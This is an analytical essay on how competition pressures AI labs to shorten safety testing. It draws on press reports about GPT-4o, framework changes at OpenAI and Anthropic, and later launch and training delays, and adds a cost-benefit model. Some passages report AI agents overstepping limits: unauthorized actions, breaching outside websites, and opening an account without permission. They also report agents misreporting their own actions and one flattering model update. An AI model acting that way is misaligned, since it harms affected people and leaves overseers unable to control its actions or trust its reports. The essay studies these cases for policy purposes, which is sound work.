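OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One person said staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

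A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests had taken a single week. This person said the time was sufficient but "squeezed", and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The sources were anonymous, but people on both sides described a very short test, so the dispute is mainly about whether a week was enough.

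*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that OpenAI staff had worked 20-hour days and that an analysis finished after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its August 2024 system card, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as borderline medium, and its framework at the time allowed the release of medium-risk models. If the published rating is right, a longer review would have reached the same decision, but OpenAI couldn't have known that when it launched the model in May.

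In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

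OpenAI explained the shorter testing times instead of denying them, so the report is good evidence that testing got shorter. The six-month figure is a less reliable baseline because OpenAI said at GPT-4's launch that it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned, which includes training as well as testing.

Automation works well for tests with fixed questions, since a program can ask a new model thousands of them overnight. It helps much less when testers, such as biologists or hackers, need time to learn how to get the best out of a model, as METR did with o3.

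### Earlier checkpoints, missing tests and late reports

Labs' own documents provide the best evidence that testers sometimes get an earlier checkpoint, as they did with o1. A former OpenAI employee told the *Financial Times* that releasing a different model from the one evaluated was bad practice. OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical". A lab might give testers an early checkpoint even without a deadline, but deadlines matter more at the end, when the lab must decide whether to repeat the important tests on the final version.

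The same newspaper reported that OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models to test how much harm they could do if misused, for example by helping to make a virus more transmissible. According to the report, the company had done this only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. The reason could be cost or technical difficulty rather than haste.

In July 2025, OpenAI also postponed its first open-weight model in years, which Sam Altman said needed more safety tests. OpenAI had a strong reason to be careful, because it couldn't recall the weights once it released them. Before releasing the model on 5 August, the company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and tested that version.

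Evidence that a lab accepted a weaker result is harder to find. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, had overruled her staff's risk evaluation, which concluded that the chatbot Bard wasn't ready. Google was hurrying to respond to ChatGPT at the time. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and that senior leaders had then approved a limited, experimental launch.

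Both accounts suggest that Google knew about serious concerns and launched the product anyway. Calling it an experiment probably made this easier, since reviewers may accept faults in an experiment that they would reject in a finished product. The label does little to protect users if the product gives them bad medical advice.

Labs also publish some safety reports after launch. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card nearly three months after announcing the model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model in 2025. When a report is late, outsiders can't point out a flaw until people are already using the model, although the delay doesn't prove that the tests were late.

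After its agents reached outside systems, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pausing unsafe tests was sensible, but a lab that does this without moving the launch date has less time to test the model.

A company can skip a review, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India. Keach Hagey also reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go before the joint safety board, but the company's top lawyer told Murati he had said no such thing. This press report doesn't establish whether a deadline or a misunderstanding was to blame.

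### Claims in court

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the company brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. OpenAI disputes the family's claims.

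The one-week figure had already appeared in *The Washington Post*, so the complaint is not an independent second source for it. The allegation about Altman is more specific, and emails or sworn testimony could help settle it. Lawsuits may eventually produce the best evidence about deadlines, because a court can order a company to hand over schedules and messages that it would not otherwise publish.

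The family would still have to show that the short testing period contributed to the harm. Soon after the suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A few days of testing with very long conversations might have found this problem, but a month of single-question tests probably would not have. So a court would need to know which tests OpenAI left out, as well as how long it tested.

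Tech Policy Press reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states followed in October, alleging that the company had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. In November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported, California sued over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The California case concerns models under internal testing, so it could reveal more about the pace of OpenAI's research than about its launch dates.

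### Rules that refer to rivals

Competition can also affect a review through a lab's written rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

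These conditions should prevent OpenAI from lowering its standards quietly, but they still allow it to lower them a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% if it judged the extra risk to be small, because it would still be more protective than the rival. The clause is not evidence that OpenAI has done this.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

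Appendix A of the new policy makes some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. According to *TIME*, Anthropic promised to match or surpass its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic would make both of those judgements itself, and leadership is hard to define when companies are close together. If three labs with the same rule were roughly level, each could decide that it wasn't the leader, and none would have to wait.

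The argument for such rules is that one careful lab can't solve the problem alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's warning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. The careful lab would lose researchers, and its customers would switch to the less careful lab's models.

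This argument is most persuasive when a rival already sells an equally capable model. It is much weaker when the lab is ahead, because waiting then delays the spread of a new danger, as it did during Project Glasswing. The argument also applies more to a long halt in research than to an extra week of testing, which would seldom make a lab lose its place in the industry.

Critics expected voluntary promises to weaken. Obsolete quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading lab, who predicted in February 2024 that such promises would work only until companies came close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure would outweigh them. The two rule changes fit that prediction, although labs also had reason to revise thresholds they had written before they understood the risks well.

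Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that other companies then became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that it works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else.

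Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but doubts the strategy. He thinks Anthropic's example encourages other labs to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standard badly inadequate. He also suspects that some applicants mention safety to help them get the job.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

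In August 2026, Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were diverging on safety, which could put their releases on different timetables as both prepared to go public. Both companies announced delays that autumn.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *The Wall Street Journal* had already broken the story, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

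OpenAI had made the model more persistent, which helps an agent get past obstacles but can also make it ignore limits. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". An agent that stops at every error message is annoying, but it is much worse if the agent gets past the error by opening an account it has no permission to use, especially if it then hides what it did.

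This is good evidence that a review can stop a launch at OpenAI. After the flattering GPT-4o update, the company promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release, and here it did. This time the reviewers could also cite two scores that had worsened, instead of a vague feeling.

Waiting was easier than usual for OpenAI because customers already had new models to use. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller models the week before the decision. But customers did not get what Gangwar describes as an expected major improvement in working without human help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

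Another failure would also have been unusually damaging for OpenAI, which had recently admitted that its agents had breached American government websites and an Australian health statistics site, and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), and its president was due at a White House event the next day. OpenAI might have decided differently if a rival had just overtaken it and it had faced no public scrutiny.

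### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. The company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Some news reports wrongly described this as a postponed release.

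Amodei said Anthropic had delayed its next AI model to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

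*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Amodei's essay on two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for them. It had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

| Delay | Trigger | Who decided | Work done | Cost |
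|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on scope and honest reporting | OpenAI, where the chief executive or a delegate normally decides | More safeguards for OpenAI's most advanced models generally | The planned October launch |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | A wish for better security and alignment | Anthropic, as announced by Amodei | Protecting weights, alignment work, moving staff | At least six weeks |
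| Release of new Anthropic models | Classifiers below the required standard | Anthropic | Improving the classifiers | Later launches |
| Full use of a model inside Anthropic | Unfinished testing and controls | Anthropic | Further tests, stronger monitoring | Less help from the model for staff |

The release pause is the most relevant to pre-launch review, because a specific weakness led Anthropic to hold back models it could have sold. The pretraining delay may do more for security, since it gives Anthropic time to prepare protections for the weights before they exist. But it doesn't guarantee a longer final review, because Anthropic could start six weeks late and then rush the last tests to catch up.

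Amodei called the six-week training delay very substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Outsiders can't easily check the reason for such a delay, since a company could present one with an ordinary cause, such as late hardware, as caution. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help by checking the original schedule.

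Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so the rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution, but it suggests that announcing a delay isn't always expensive.

Anthropic was also under pressure to slow down. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Mowshowitz's overall view is that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, sometimes does it only because it is forced to, and sometimes doesn't do it. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened in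 November.

### What another week is worth

A simple calculation shows why a sensible lab might launch too early. Suppose that another week of testing would make a serious failure less likely. If the lab considers only its own money, it gains from waiting when:

fall in the probability of failure × the lab's own loss from a failure > cost of the week

In an example with invented numbers, another week of review would reduce the probability of failure by one percentage point. A failure would cost the lab $2 billion, and the delay would cost it $50 million. The expected benefit to the lab of waiting is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. This is $30 million less than the cost of the delay, so the lab decides to launch.

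Now suppose the failure would cost society $10 billion in total, including the lab's $2 billion. The rest falls on people such as patients whose hospital has to shut down its computer systems. The expected benefit of waiting is then $100 million, twice the cost of the week's delay, so the lab should wait.

In this example, a safety researcher and a sales director could disagree about the launch even if both are careful and have their facts right, because only one of them counts the hospital's losses.

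The example also gives a reason to stop testing eventually. If a second week of testing would reduce the probability of failure by only 0.4 percentage points, it would save society an expected $40 million but cost $50 million, so the lab should launch after the first week.

With these figures, waiting another week is worthwhile for society if it reduces the probability of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points, but for the lab only if it reduces it by more than 2.5. In practice, no lab can measure a one-point change in the probability of a rare disaster, so an executive who wants to launch can easily choose an estimate below 2.5 and sincerely believe it.

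A rival's launch increases what a lab loses with each week of delay, while a recent scandal increases what it would lose from another failure. These pressures may help explain why OpenAI tested GPT-4o so quickly in May 2024, just before Google's conference, and why it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, when the company was already in trouble over its agents.

### Changing the incentives

**Liability makes the lab pay for more of the harm.** In the example, waiting is worthwhile if the lab expects to lose more than $5 billion from a failure. A failure would cost the lab $2 billion and others $8 billion. If the lab thinks there is a 50% chance that courts will make it pay for others' losses too, its expected loss is $6 billion and it waits. At a 25% chance, its expected loss is $4 billion and it launches.

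That 50% could be hard to reach. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, even if a criminal misused it, and might also have to prove that the lab had been careless. A very large disaster could cost more than the lab owns, leaving it unable to pay everyone.

One advantage of liability is that nobody has to decide in advance how long a test should take. It also helps staff argue for more time, because a memo asking for one more week could look very bad in court if the company ignored it. A badly run company might respond by discouraging such memos.

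Amodei wants to keep existing liability for carelessness alongside new regulation, and thinks obeying the regulation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

**Shared rules reduce the cost of waiting.** Suppose two labs have the same figures, and $40 million of the $50 million cost of a one-week delay comes from customers who switch to the other lab because it launches first. If both labs wait, neither loses those customers, and the week costs each lab only $10 million. The table shows how much one lab gains or loses compared with both launching immediately.

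| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab waits** | +$10 million | −$30 million |
| **Lab launches** | +$40 million | 0 |

Each lab does better by launching, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both waited. Anthropic described this collective-action problem when it dropped its pledge. A rule that applied to both labs would solve it here, even if neither cared about the wider harm.

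In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for coordination, which would let companies take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. He warns that some agreements would be legally difficult without government support. One reason is that competition authorities may object when rivals agree on launch dates.

A shared rule also has to account for competition from labs it doesn't cover. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two extra weeks of testing would use up little of that lead, but a year-long halt could use up all of it.

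In his November essay, Amodei discussed two ways a government could slow AI development. It could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities until their safeguards improve. He prefers blocking because it gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. A lab that finished its safety work early could launch early, whereas a computing limit would make it wait with everyone else.

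**A minimum test period guarantees time for testing, but not its quality.** If the law required four weeks between the final checkpoint and the launch, the lab in the example couldn't gain by skipping a week. Outside evaluators would benefit most, since many have had less time than that. But a lab that did nothing useful in those weeks would make its customers wait without making the model safer. Companies might also come to treat four weeks as the normal length, even for a model that needed ten.

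Anthropic plans to try a related rule on itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that could improve later ones. Amodei suggested the law might eventually require 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The trial doesn't cover public release, but it should show whether staff find serious problems during the wait and whether two weeks is long enough to fix them.

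For public releases, regulators would also have to decide which changes to a model require a new test period. A good rule would require one after any further training that made the model more capable, because otherwise a lab could submit an early checkpoint and keep changing the model until launch day. The rule would also let the lab make small safety fixes and retest only the behaviour they might affect, so that a lab that found a dangerous bug in the last week wouldn't have to choose between leaving it in and waiting another month.
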